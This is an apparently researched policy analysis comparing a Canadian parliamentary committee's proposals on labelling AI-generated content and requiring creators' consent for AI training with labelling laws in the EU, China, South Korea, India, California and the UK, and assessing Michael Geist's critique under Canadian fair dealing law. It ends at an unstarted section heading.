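The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video their AI systems produce so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. The mark can be invisible, but providers must offer a way to detect it. The requirement covers both human work altered by AI and content made entirely by AI, but not cases where the system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exempt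 computer code, image captions and intermediate material from film and game production.

Deployers have to tell people directly, but only about deep fakes and some published text. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would wrongly appear authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood would probably need a label even if she resembled no real woman. A video of mice arguing about cheese, one of the Commission's examples, would not need one. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "existing" more literally.

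People must be able to see or hear the deployer's notice by the time they first encounter the content. The deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark or put the notice in the terms of use. A notice at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

Article 50 places no labelling duty on a platform or broadcaster that merely passes on other people's content. The European Commission only encourages these companies to preserve marks and help people find the marks. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deceptive media, including fakes made without AI, among the steps that very large platforms may take to reduce risks. Article 50 also exempts private individuals whose use of AI is purely personal, even if they post a deep fake on social media.

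Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires an AI company to mark the pictures its system generates, but it doesn't require a user who posts one on Facebook, or Facebook itself, to label it. Recommendation 3 of the Canadian committee's report would nearly reverse these duties.

### Films, songs and news under EU law

Under Article 50, the deployer must still disclose a deep fake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission gives a film with a de-aged actor as an example. Colour correction, standard special effects and AI backgrounds behind real actors generally don't count as deep fakes. These rules cover much of what the Motion Picture Association–Canada wanted.

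It is less clear where a film should carry the notice. People must be informed no later than their first exposure to the content, and the Commission applies that deadline to artistic works too. A line in the closing credits may therefore come too late, and an opening card would be safer.

The Commission counts AI songs that resemble the style of existing artists as artistic deep fakes. An invented band such as The Velvet Sundown would probably also be covered if listeners would mistake its synthetic singer for a real one. Randy Travis's recreated voice might also need a notice, because Article 50 has no exception for performers who consent.

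The rule for text is narrower and covers only AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so an AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper's AI summary of an article needs a label only if it doesn't meet both conditions, whereas recommendation 3 would seem to require one either way. The Commission expects reviewers to check facts, not just correct grammar. If an AI tool substantially rewrites the text after the editor approves it, the publisher loses the exemption.

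The dubious biographies of Mark Carney would very likely fall under this rule. The Commission describes a similar case, an AI-generated, self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed, and concludes that it needs a label. But the duty to label falls on whoever used AI to produce the book, and they may be hard to trace. Amazon would have no duty under Article 50 to check, and a dishonest seller could claim to have reviewed the text.

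### The EU code of practice

Article 50 leaves the technical details open. Six independent experts wrote a voluntary code to fill them in, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026. The code generally requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one.

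The 200-token threshold looks optimistic. Bontcheva and colleagues state that current methods achieve "at least a basic level of reliability" at that length, but Nemecek and colleagues' simple detector missed most watermarked passages that long. The code also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, as Anthropic does, so ordinary readers may be unable to check an article for a watermark.

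According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code divided content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted", much as the Canadian committee later did. The assisted category included voice replacement and even small colour changes that altered a picture's meaning, such as changing someone's skin tone. Under Article 50 itself, however, deployers must disclose a deep fake whether AI generated it or only manipulated it. The final code includes an optional EU icon in three variants, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page presents as an easy way for deployers to comply.

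Companies that sign can better predict how regulators will treat them, because regulators will mainly check whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they comply, so not signing isn't evidence that a company breaks the law. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers, but the music generators Suno and Udio were not on the Commission's list that summer. The deployers who signed included Lufthansa, Bulgari and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, but no major Hollywood studio or record company.

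### When the EU duties began

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gave providers until 2 December to start marking output from systems already on the market. A company that launched an image generator in September had to mark its pictures from the first day. Deployers got no extension, so a newspaper that published unreviewed AI articles had to label them from August, even if it used an older system.

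That extension has now expired. Nobody has to go back and mark content or label deep fakes made before 2 August. The rule for text depends on the release date, so an unreviewed AI article written in July needs a label if the publisher first released it in August.

The extension may explain some of the missing public detectors that Indicator and WITNESS noted in late August, because companies with older systems did not yet have to provide one. Repeating the test now would give much better evidence of compliance. The list of signatories is weak evidence, since Bontcheva and colleagues state that even following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

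Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a production company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and anyone can file a complaint.

### China puts duties on everyone in the chain

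China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. Four agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them together with a mandatory technical standard. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

AI companies must put information in each file's metadata, including the company's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a service could confuse the public, the company must also add a label that people can see or hear. These services include chatbots that write like a person, voice cloning and face swapping. The label for an audio file can be a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm.

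Platforms have to look for these marks and display a notice suited to the evidence:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells users that it is.
- If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares AI use, the platform says the content may be AI-generated.
- If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

This system reduces the harm from false detections, a problem the Canadian committee did not address. If a detector wrongly flagged a musician's recording, the song would be labelled as suspected AI content, which is still unfair but less damaging than a label stating that AI made it.

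Users must declare AI content when they publish it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. The measures have no separate rule for art. A user can ask an AI company for a file without the visible label. The company must first explain the user's duty to label the file, and must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. A democratic government that copied this exemption would have to consider how these records affect the privacy of satirists and other critics.

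The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other Chinese laws. The Cyberspace Administration has been enforcing the measures, and in February 2026 it announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This is evidence that the regulator is active, but the share of Chinese AI content that carries a label can't be calculated from the number of accounts.

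### South Korea regulates AI businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI must tell users in advance that a service uses it, and must indicate that the output came from AI. Ordinary output, such as a cartoon, can carry a mark that only software can read, if the user is also told. Sounds, images and videos that people could mistake for real ones must carry a notice that is clear to the audience. As in the EU, artistic works can carry the notice in a way that does not interfere with people's enjoyment of them.

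The duties apply to companies that supply AI products and services. Under the science ministry's guidance, users of AI have no duty to label, and users include film studios that use AI as a tool and people who post generated videos. The law therefore covers the company that makes a voice generator but not a producer who uses its output in a song, which leaves out most of the people the Canadian committee had in mind.

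The penalties are light. A company that fails to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won, or about US$20,000. One that leaves the label off its output can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so there is little enforcement to learn from yet.

### India and realistic fakes

India amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026, effective on the 20th. The changes cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio and visual material that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. The definition excludes text on its own. It also excludes routine edits, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, and good-faith work on documents and teaching materials, as long as neither misleads.

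In India, companies that offer tools for making synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Audio must begin with a spoken notice. Social media services with more than five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label the content where needed. The Canadian committee left open who should look for undeclared AI content.

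In October 2025, the government proposed that labels cover at least 10% of the picture or the first 10% of an audio clip, which would be 18 seconds of a three-minute song. It dropped those figures from the final rules.

A platform that knowingly breaks the rules can lose its legal immunity for what users post. This could cost a large company far more than a fixed fine, but it also gives the company a reason to label or remove anything doubtful. Canadian artists would have reason to worry about a similar penalty, because detectors often make mistakes on partly edited work.

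### California starts with the AI companies

California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but legislators postponed it to 2 August. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems create, and offer the public a free detection tool. They must also let users add a visible label, but the law does not guarantee that audiences will see one because adding it is optional.

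The Act does not cover text. It also exempts products that offer only video games, television, films or similar experiences that users did not generate. Each violation carries a US$5,000 penalty, and each day of non-compliance counts as a new violation. The state attorney general and local government lawyers can sue.

From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users will have to check files for standard provenance metadata, show users any information it contains about AI, and avoid knowingly removing it. This would address many of the failures that Indicator found on Instagram and elsewhere. It is doubtful whether the duty will cover Spotify, because a music-streaming service does not clearly fit any of the listed categories. From 2028, new cameras and phones must let users attach provenance information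 to what they record.

### The United Kingdom's taskforce

In March 2026, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the UK Parliament, made a request very close to recommendation 3. It wanted common standards for labelling AI content and asked the government to consider legally requiring labels on wholly AI-generated material. In its reply of 15 May, the government offered a taskforce on best practice and support for "market-led tools and standards", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

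The UK government had already announced the taskforce on 18 March in a ministerial statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), and promised an interim report for the autumn. It accepted that labels can help consumers and may protect them against disinformation. But the taskforce's job is to make proposals to the government, so its reports will not require anyone to label AI content. On 22 May, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan still described setting up the taskforce as a commitment in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

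### How the committee's text compares

| | Content | Who must act | Type of mark | Main exemptions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian committee | All fully AI-generated content; a framework for AI-assisted content | Platforms, broadcasters, public institutions, cultural organizations and possibly others | Visible if fully AI-generated; metadata, watermarks or similar if assisted | None | None proposed |
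| EU | AI output in general; deep fakes and some public-interest text | AI companies; professional users | Hidden on output; visible or audible on deep fakes and text | Standard editing, personal use, reviewed text; lighter rule for art | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | AI companies, platforms, users | Hidden and visible | Unlabelled files on request, with records | Under other laws |
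| South Korea | Generative AI output; stricter for realistic fakes | AI businesses | Hidden mark with a notice to the user; clear notice on realistic fakes | People who only use AI as a tool; lighter rule for art | 30 million won |
| India | Realistic audio and visual content | AI tools, large platforms, uploaders | Visible or audible, plus metadata | Routine edits, good-faith documents | Loss of immunity |
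| California | Images, video, audio | Large AI companies; large platforms from 2027 | Hidden; visible label optional | Text, smaller systems, non-user-generated entertainment | US$5,000 per violation per day |
| UK | No new duty | Taskforce to advise government | To be proposed | – | – |

The committee would require visible labels on far more content than the EU does, including a machine-written fantasy novel, a reviewed news summary and the video of the arguing mice. India would not require labels on any of the three, because the first two are text and nobody would mistake the video for real footage. California would let the person who generated the video decide whether to add a visible label. South Korea would accept a hidden mark on the video as long as its maker knew that AI had produced it.

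China's rules are about as broad in scope as the committee's proposal, but much more exact. They specify what an AI company must record, what a platform must look for and what it must tell users when the evidence is uncertain. The committee left all of that to later standards and guidelines. Its proposal is also vaguer about consequences than any of the five laws, although South Korea's law, which is precise about labels, does little to punish a company that omits them.

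All five laws expressly place duties on companies that supply AI tools, which recommendation 3 does not. Canada could benefit from marks that those companies add because of foreign law, but only if the companies add them everywhere. OpenAI's October announcement about marking text, for example, covered only the EU.

Some Canadian companies already have to follow the European rules. Article 50 applies to deployers outside the EU who direct their content there, and the European Commission counts those who post a deep fake on the open internet among them. A Toronto studio that releases a film in France with a de-aged actor must disclose the effect to audiences there. If Canada required a different notice in a different part of the film, the studio would have to prepare two versions.

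## Why did Michael Geist attack the lead recommendation, and is the criticism sound?

Recommendation 1(c) could also give Canada its own rule on AI training material, requiring developers to get creators' consent before training on their works. Michael Geist argued in *AI Without Canada*, an April 2026 post, that this would leave Canadian culture out of the models. Hugh Stephens, a former diplomat and Time Warner executive who blogs in favour of strong copyright, replied in May with *Like Wasps at a Picnic*.

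Geist is right that the committee's proposed rule is strict by international standards and goes further than several of the groups it was meant to help had asked for. His prediction that developers would drop Canadian works is much less certain, and so is his view that Canadian law already allows most AI training.

### What recommendation 1 asks for

Creators' groups urged the committee to follow three principles, which they call ART: authorization, remuneration and transparency. Under these principles, developers should get permission to use a work, pay for it and disclose that they used it. The committee based recommendation 1 on them.

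Part (a), on applying the Copyright Act to AI-generated content, can be read as giving AI output its own copyright, which most creative-industry witnesses opposed. Maryse Beaulieu of Copibec, a Quebec collective that licenses published works, said the current Act gives purely AI-made content no copyright and already has the tools to deal with it. According to Playback's *Human authorship and copyright in the face of AI* (2025), Warren Sonoda of the Directors Guild urged the government to reaffirm that the author of a copyrightable work must be human. Alexandra Kearney, the game developer, was the main dissenter, warning against a definition of authorship that excludes "the computational".

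The House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage summarized the testimony as rejecting copyright for machine-made output, so it very probably did not mean to create such a copyright. Neither Geist nor Stephens addressed the ambiguity.

Part (b) would make developers disclose the sources of their training data. The committee did not say whether a "source" means one song or a collection of a million web pages. A songwriter who wants payment needs to know whether a particular song was used, but the EU's AI Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary", which may not identify individual songs. Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada said better records exist than companies admit, because leaked training sets contained lists of YouTube links with genres and artists' names. John Illingworth, who speaks for book publishers, was more cautious and told members it might sometimes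 be impossible to reconstruct what companies had used in the past.

Geist agrees with much of part (b). He told the committee that transparency should be "basic table stakes", because people can't refuse the use of their work unless they know about it.

Geist objects to part (c), which would require "prior authorization" for training. It also covers text and data mining, which means copying large amounts of material so that software can find patterns in it. Generative AI depends on such copying, but so do linguists who trace how a word's meaning changed across 10,000 novels. The committee included no exception for universities or libraries. Part (c) could be read more narrowly, because the sentence begins with the training of AI systems, but the linguists may well be training a small model too.

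Part (c) is also unclear about who must agree. It refers to creators' own authorization, but many creators have signed their copyright over to a publisher or record label. Vicky Mochama of Press Forward thought an author should decide whether a publisher may finish a book with AI. Under ordinary copyright law, that would depend on their contract.

### Would Canada be an outlier?

Geist opened by arguing that requiring consent in advance would set Canada apart from its peers. He cited the EU, Japan, Singapore and Israel, and Stephens complained that he had left out the United Kingdom and Australia. The table includes all six jurisdictions.

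| Place | Commercial AI training | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed unless the rights holder opts out | Developer needs lawful access to the work |
| Japan | Generally allowed, with no opt-out | Must not unreasonably harm the owner or aim to reproduce a work's expression for people to enjoy |
| Singapore | Allowed, even if a contract forbids it | Developer needs lawful access |
| Israel | Generally fair use, in the government's opinion | Courts need not follow the opinion |
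| UK | No specific exception | Researchers may mine works for non-commercial purposes |
| Australia | No specific exception | Ordinary fair dealing rules apply |
| Canada now | Unsettled | Depends on fair dealing |
| Canada under 1(c) | Only with prior consent | No exceptions stated |

Stephens is right that the omission matters. The UK and Australia are closer to Canada in law than any of Geist's four examples, because they too permit unlicensed copying only for listed purposes. In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception with an opt-out as its preferred option. Stephens says 97% of respondents "trashed" it. More precisely, about 3% chose it, and most of the others wanted developers to get a licence in every case. Anyone could respond, and creators had campaigned hard, so the figure is poor evidence of public opinion, but it did show the government how little support the idea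 had among the people most concerned. The government published a report on copyright and AI in March 2026 (cited in Copibec's 2026 pre-budget submission) and no longer has a preferred option.

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025, three days before Geist testified. He still presented such exceptions to the committee as something Canada needed to match.

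Stephens is less convincing about Geist's examples. He describes Singapore as a country with American-style fair use, which leaves the details to judges, but Singapore also has a specific exception for computational data analysis. He says Japan drew its exception narrowly. Japan's exception does have limits, and Geist mentioned the main one, but it still lets a company train a commercial model without asking permission.

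Canada would therefore not be alone on commercial training, but it would be much more isolated on research. The EU lets universities and other research bodies mine works they can lawfully read, and rights holders cannot opt out. The UK has a similar rule. A team in Montreal would need permission for an analysis that teams in Paris and Manchester could run without it. This supports the "outlier" claim better than anything in Geist's post, though Parliament could avoid the problem by adding a one-clause exception for research.

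The UK and Australia also did less than the committee proposed. They declined to create an exception and relied on their existing copyright law, whereas Recommendation 1(c) calls on the Canadian government to "establish" a requirement.

### The trouble with opting out

Geist would prefer a better opt-out than the current one. Website owners mostly opt out of AI training through robots.txt, a small text file listing pages that visiting software should not access. They have long used the same file to control search engines. Geist told the House of Commons committee that relying on it for AI was somewhat inappropriate, because a newspaper should be able to stay out of a language model and still appear in searches. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google, now recognize a separate opt-out for training.

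A robots.txt file helps a newspaper more than a musician. Music Canada pointed out in its brief that songs appear on many platforms the artists do not control, such as Spotify, where a singer cannot add the file. Arezki Raab of Copibec said that the software collecting material regularly ignores the file or never checks it. Véronique Guèvremont, the Laval law professor, added that artists who opt out have almost no way to find out whether anyone respected their choice.

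These are good objections to current opt-outs, but the last one also applies to opt-in. A company that ignores refusals can just as easily use work without consent, and the artist would find it no easier to notice. The advantage of opt-in is that in court, the developer would have to produce a licence instead of the artist having to prove a refusal. Both systems need the disclosure in part (b).

Other witnesses objected to opt-out in principle. Erin Finlay of Access Copyright said that it "flips copyright on its head". Chip Sutherland, a lawyer who manages the singer Feist, compared it to coming home to find a stranger watching the baseball game in his living room, and being told that he had never opted out. Stephens made a similar comparison to picnickers on his front lawn.

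The comparison only partly works. The stranger is using a room that Sutherland wants to use, whereas Feist can still sell and perform a song after a company has copied it. Copyright has also always had exceptions that let people use a work without asking. But Sutherland is right that the default matters, since most people will never fill in a form or edit a robots.txt file. If they do nothing, companies can train on their work under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule.

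Copyright covers far more people than professional artists. Someone who writes a long forum post about canoe repair owns the copyright in it but belongs to no collective, and may have died or lost access to the account. A developer could negotiate with SOCAN for the work of thousands of songwriters at once, but would struggle to trace the person who wrote that post. Strict opt-in would therefore tend to favour large catalogues over the amateur writing that makes up much of the web.

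### Would developers leave Canadian works out?

Geist's most prominent argument was that developers will do without Canadian works if using them becomes slow or expensive, because those works are a small fraction of the world's training material. He predicted that people who ask AI systems about books, history or politics would then get answers with less Canadian content.

Geist cited the Online News Act as a precedent. Parliament passed it in 2023 to make large platforms bargain with publishers over payment for news. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and was still blocking it when its representatives testified in October 2025. Geist said that poorer substitutes had taken the place of the blocked news and that news organizations had lost readers.

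The precedent is more mixed than Geist suggests. Google faced the same law, but it kept linking to news and agreed to pay. At the hearing, a Meta representative explained the difference to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage by saying that publishers put their own stories on Facebook to get readers, while a search engine collects news because its users expect to find it. AI developers also collect material themselves, and they need good writing for their products to work. By Meta's reasoning, they resemble Google.

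Meta also testified that any one piece of data has only a marginal effect on a model, which supports Geist. A developer might need good songs without needing Canadian ones. Patrick Rogers of Music Canada told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that AI companies want *Sgt. Pepper's*, *Pet Sounds* and *Folklore*, not the work of "your brother's college band". He meant to show how valuable music is, but those albums are by the Beatles, the Beach Boys and Taylor Swift, and a developer could license all three without licensing any Canadian artists.

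Geist also said that Rudyard Griffiths of The Hub had made "the same point more bluntly". But Griffiths was complaining that publishers lost bargaining power in the Google deal. A consent rule would give them back some of that power, unless they had already signed it away.

Blocking links is also technically very different from leaving works out of training. Meta could quickly remove news from every Canadian's feed and restore it just as quickly. A model already trained on Canadian novels retains their influence, which is difficult to remove. The reliable method is to retrain the model without those novels, which is very expensive. If McGuffin is right that companies have already scraped nearly every Canadian song, Canadian work is already in the models.

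The effect of a boycott would appear gradually, as companies replaced old models with new ones. The boycott would also be incomplete, because works do not carry a reliable mark of nationality. A filter that dropped every website ending in ".ca" would still let through Margaret Atwood's novels on American sites and foreign reporting on Canada. Canadians would therefore find an exclusion harder to notice and reverse than they did with Facebook.

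The effect of 1(c) would depend largely on how far it reached. Copyright law normally governs copying within a country, and most of the largest models come from companies that can train them in the United States. If Parliament applied the rule only to copying in Canada, those companies could keep using Canadian works abroad, subject to American law. Canadian culture would stay in the models and creators would gain little. The burden would fall on developers that train in Canada, who would need permission that their American competitors might not. If Parliament applied the rule to every model on sale in Canada, foreign companies would have a reason to drop Canadian works or withdraw products.

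In his opening statement to the committee, *We Need More Canada in the Training Data*, Geist (2025) warned that AI development would move abroad and that Canadian content would disappear from the models. These two risks are largely alternatives, because a developer that has moved its training out of reach of Canadian copyright law has less reason to avoid Canadian works.

The committee heard one small piece of evidence that exclusion can happen. Nikita Roy, who trains newsrooms to use AI, told members that ChatGPT did not show stories from the Canadian publishers suing its maker, OpenAI, and used foreign sources to answer questions about Canada. Her example concerns the articles ChatGPT looks up to answer a question, not the ones used to train its models, and a lawsuit rather than a regulation prompted the omission. Still, it shows that a company in a dispute may accept worse answers to avoid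 legal risk.

Sutherland did not mind if artists were left out by choice. "If Feist isn't in it, who cares?" he said. That seems right for one singer, but Acadians, the French-speaking community of Atlantic Canada, have more to lose. Companies have collected less material from them than from Quebecers, and Marc-Olivier Ducharme of ArtIA said that makes the models' biases against Acadians stronger. If Acadian publishers all held out for payment, big developers would have little commercial reason to pay. The committee's proposals for public data infrastructure and community-run data trusts might help Acadians, and Geist also supports publicly funded AI with more Canadian material.

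### Is training already fair dealing?

The Copyright Act's fair dealing provisions let people use works without permission for certain purposes. Geist argues that most text and data mining for AI training "would likely qualify" as fair dealing. If he is right, recommendation 1(c) would take away an existing right, and the committee would have proposed copyright reform without admitting it. Stephens calls Geist's reading of the law "doubtful to say the least".

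Meta went further than Geist and said that training does not involve copyright at all, because its models extract facts and patterns, which nobody owns. But a developer has to copy works before software can find patterns in them, and the Act gives the owner control over copying, even if Meta's description may be fair for a finished model. Finlay replied that if training did not engage copyright, developers would not need an exception. By the same reasoning, if unlicensed training is "infringement—full stop", as Rogers said, creators do not need recommendation 1(c).

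The leading case on fair dealing is *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Publishers sued a Toronto law library for photocopying court decisions and parts of legal books for lawyers who asked for them. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously sided with the library. It called fair dealing a user's right and set out a two-stage test. The person who copied must show first that the purpose is listed in the Copyright Act, and then that the dealing was fair.

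The list is research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review and news reporting. Stephens finds it hard to imagine which of these would cover AI training. Research is the obvious candidate, and the Court has interpreted it broadly. In *CCH*, the Court counted lawyers' work for paying clients as research, and in *SOCAN v. Bell Canada* (2012), it counted listening to 30-second previews before buying a song.

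An AI company could say that it studies works to learn how language or music is put together. But the lawyers and music buyers wanted to read or hear the works, and the Court protected the librarians and sellers who helped them. A developer copies for its own purposes, and its customers usually don't see the original. A judge could decide that this is manufacturing, with research as a small part.

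If the developer passed that stage, the judge would weigh six factors:

| Factor | Argument for the developer | Argument for the rights holder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding patterns is a form of analysis | The goal is a product to sell |
| Character | The public never sees the copies | Companies copy on a huge scale and may keep the files |
| Amount | Copying a whole work can be fair | Developers usually copy whole works |
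| Alternatives | Short extracts would teach a model less | Some training could use works that are out of copyright |
| Nature of the work | Most of the material is already public | Some comes from pirated or subscriber-only collections |
| Effect on the work | A model rarely replaces one particular book | Its output competes with the authors it learned from |

The scale of the copying may count against developers less than one would expect. In *Bell*, the Court judged the amount by how much of each song a listener heard, not by the total number of previews. It worried that counting totals would make almost any use of digital works look unfair.

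The law on licences also favours developers. The Court held in *CCH* that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether a dealing is fair. Otherwise an owner could make any unlicensed use unfair by offering to sell permission. Witnesses' evidence that AI companies can and do buy licences is a sensible argument for changing the law, but it would carry little weight in a Canadian court under current law.

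The rights holders' best argument is probably the effect on the work. In *CCH*, the publishers produced no evidence that the library's photocopies hurt their sales. Musicians could try to show that synthetic songs take their income, although a generated country song competes with country music as a whole more than with any single recording. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), an American judge accepted that flooding a market with generated works could make training unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had not proved this was happening. American fair use, unlike Canadian fair dealing, has no list of permitted purposes, so such rulings are only a rough guide to what a Canadian judge would do.

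Whether training counts as fair dealing could easily vary from one model to another. A company that trained a translation tool on web pages it could lawfully read would have a fairly strong case, much stronger than that of a company that trained a song generator on pirated recordings. Geist may be right that "most" training is fair dealing, but both he and Stephens, who takes the other side, are more confident than the Canadian cases justify.

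### The news publishers' case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in Ontario could settle part of this. In November 2024, the owners of the Toronto Star, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada sued OpenAI for copying their articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. They want up to $20,000 per article, the most the Copyright Act allows without proof of loss.

OpenAI argued that Ontario was the wrong place to sue a foreign company over work it had done elsewhere. In November 2025, two days after the committee's last hearing, the Ontario Superior Court ruled that the case could go ahead there. The ruling was about jurisdiction and did not decide whether training infringes copyright, whether it is fair dealing, or how far the Canadian Act covers copying on servers in another country.

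The publishers also accuse OpenAI of breaking their websites' terms of use and getting around technical barriers that protect their articles. The Act's rules against breaking digital locks have no general exception for fair dealing. The publishers might therefore win on those claims and lose on the claim about training. That would help newspapers with paywalls but not an illustrator whose pictures were on an open website.

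If Parliament enacted recommendation 1(c) while the case was under way, the new law would settle the question for future training. The judge would probably still decide past training under the old law, unless Parliament made the change retroactive. The committee did not say whether the consent requirement should apply to existing models, though Illingworth had asked for payment for both past and future use.

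### Licensing deals

Supporters of consent answer Geist's prediction by pointing to companies that already pay. Finlay told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage about Microsoft's agreement with HarperCollins, Amazon's with The New York Times, and OpenAI's with News Corp, Time and Axel Springer. The committee also cited newer music deals. Universal, Sony and Warner licensed their catalogues to the AI start-up Klay in November 2025, and Warner also made agreements with Stability AI, Suno and Udio.

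These deals are strong evidence that licensing is possible. Jennifer Brown, the head of SOCAN, said her organization already processes billions of performances every quarter, and people once called licensing for streaming impossible too. However, a streaming service can count how often people play a song, while nobody can easily measure how much a song contributed to an AI model. The parties would need another way to divide payments for AI training, such as a flat fee per work.

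The deals are weaker evidence that Canada needs a new consent rule, because companies signed them without one. Most involve American companies, which did not know whether courts would accept their fair use defence and so had good reason to pay for licences. The German publisher Axel Springer made its agreement even though the EU allows training unless owners opt out. An opt-out evidently does not prevent licensing, at least for a publisher large enough to use it effectively. An exception with no opt-out, like Japan's, would leave owners with much less to sell, so Finlay and Brown had reason to oppose one.

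Finlay also listed the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the AI company agreed to pay authors and publishers US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book. The settlement does not belong with the licences, because Anthropic paid over how it got the books rather than for permission to train on them. The judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A company that buys one copy of each book and scans it could rely on the same ruling and owe the authors nothing more.

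Apart from that settlement, the examples all involve large companies. Geist does not oppose such deals, and told the committee that AI companies would pay for works that have real value to them. He thought the amounts would disappoint smaller Canadian creators. Sutherland expected independent musicians to benefit from terms that the big labels negotiate, as they had with streaming. Jonathan Roberge, who holds a Quebec research chair on AI, was less hopeful and noted that streaming licences had not earned artists a living.

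The chance to sell licences may not last, either. Wyatt Tessari-L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada told members that AI was relying less and less on human content and that scraping was probably "a passing phase". If he is right, developers could lose interest in buying licences before a slow reform takes effect. Whether Canadian works were in the training data would also matter less to both sides.

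### The witness list and the missing consensus

Geist blamed the recommendation partly on the choice of witnesses. He wrote that the "overwhelming majority" represented rights organizations, cultural industry associations and cultural policy advocates. Sorting the 43 witnesses by the body they spoke for gives these totals:

| Group | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Copyright collectives, unions, guilds and cultural associations | 22 |
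| Technology, AI and video games | 8 |
| Universities and research | 6 |
| News | 3 |
| Others, including an artist, a film producer and a music lawyer | 4 |

Cultural organizations made up a bare majority of the witnesses. Geist can get a larger majority by adding academics and others who broadly agreed with them, such as Guèvremont and Sutherland, but that counts people by their opinions. He also called Music Canada and Music Publishers Canada collective rights organizations, when they are trade associations. Only four witnesses came from copyright collectives. His underlying complaint is reasonable, since few of the eight witnesses from technology, AI and games addressed copyright law, and he was almost alone among the academics in defending a copyright exception.

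Geist had been more positive about the study in October 2025, when he wrote that it featured "a broader range of perspectives" than the government's consultation on AI. He also told members in person that they had done better than the AI minister at bringing in different views. That praise is compatible with his criticism of the recommendation, because a committee can hear many views and then follow one side.

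Stephens thought it natural that a heritage committee would hear mostly from the cultural sector, and said members had judged the arguments rather than counted the witnesses on each side. He recalled that the heritage and industry committees published conflicting reports on copyright in 2019, after which the industry committee announced that it alone was responsible for the Copyright Act. A minister reading the 2026 report should expect a similar difference, since the industry committee might have called more developers and fewer songwriters, and might well have reached another conclusion.

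Geist also claimed that witnesses with other views were "functionally absent" from the recommendations. This is true of the recommendations on copyright but not of the whole report. Recommendation 8 followed the advice of witnesses from Meta, an AI institute and a game start-up. Recommendation 7 would continue funding Canada's AI research institutes, which Kearney had urged members to protect.

Geist's last point was that the committee had admitted there was no consensus. The committee did write that the testimony "did not yield a consensus" on exactly how to balance innovation and protection, but Geist left out the rest of the sentence, which said that several clear areas of interest had emerged. The admission does not discredit recommendation 1(c), because a committee is free to choose between competing views. However, a few lines later the committee wrote that "witnesses" rejected text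 and data mining exceptions, which implies that all of them did, when Geist had asked for one.

Even the creators' side did not quite ask for the means the committee recommended. McGuffin said that for the first time in her career she had come to say, "Do not change the Copyright Act." Rogers wanted the government to enforce the Act as it is, and Brown wanted it left intact. On 22 October another witness, apparently Finlay, said creators needed no new rights for AI and Parliament should leave the Act alone. All four opposed changing the Act for AI, though they did want new rules, such as a duty to disclose training data. Stephens, who defends the report, also saw no need for a separate opt-in step, because an owner who grants a licence has already opted in. But Guèvremont reported that artists preferred opt-in, and Sutherland argued for it outright.

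The government could move closer to their position with a short amendment confirming that AI training needs a licence under the existing Act. That would look more modest than a new opt-in system, but it would still decide the fair dealing question against developers, possibly before the Ontario court had ruled on it.

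## How far have Canadian governments moved towards the committee's proposals?

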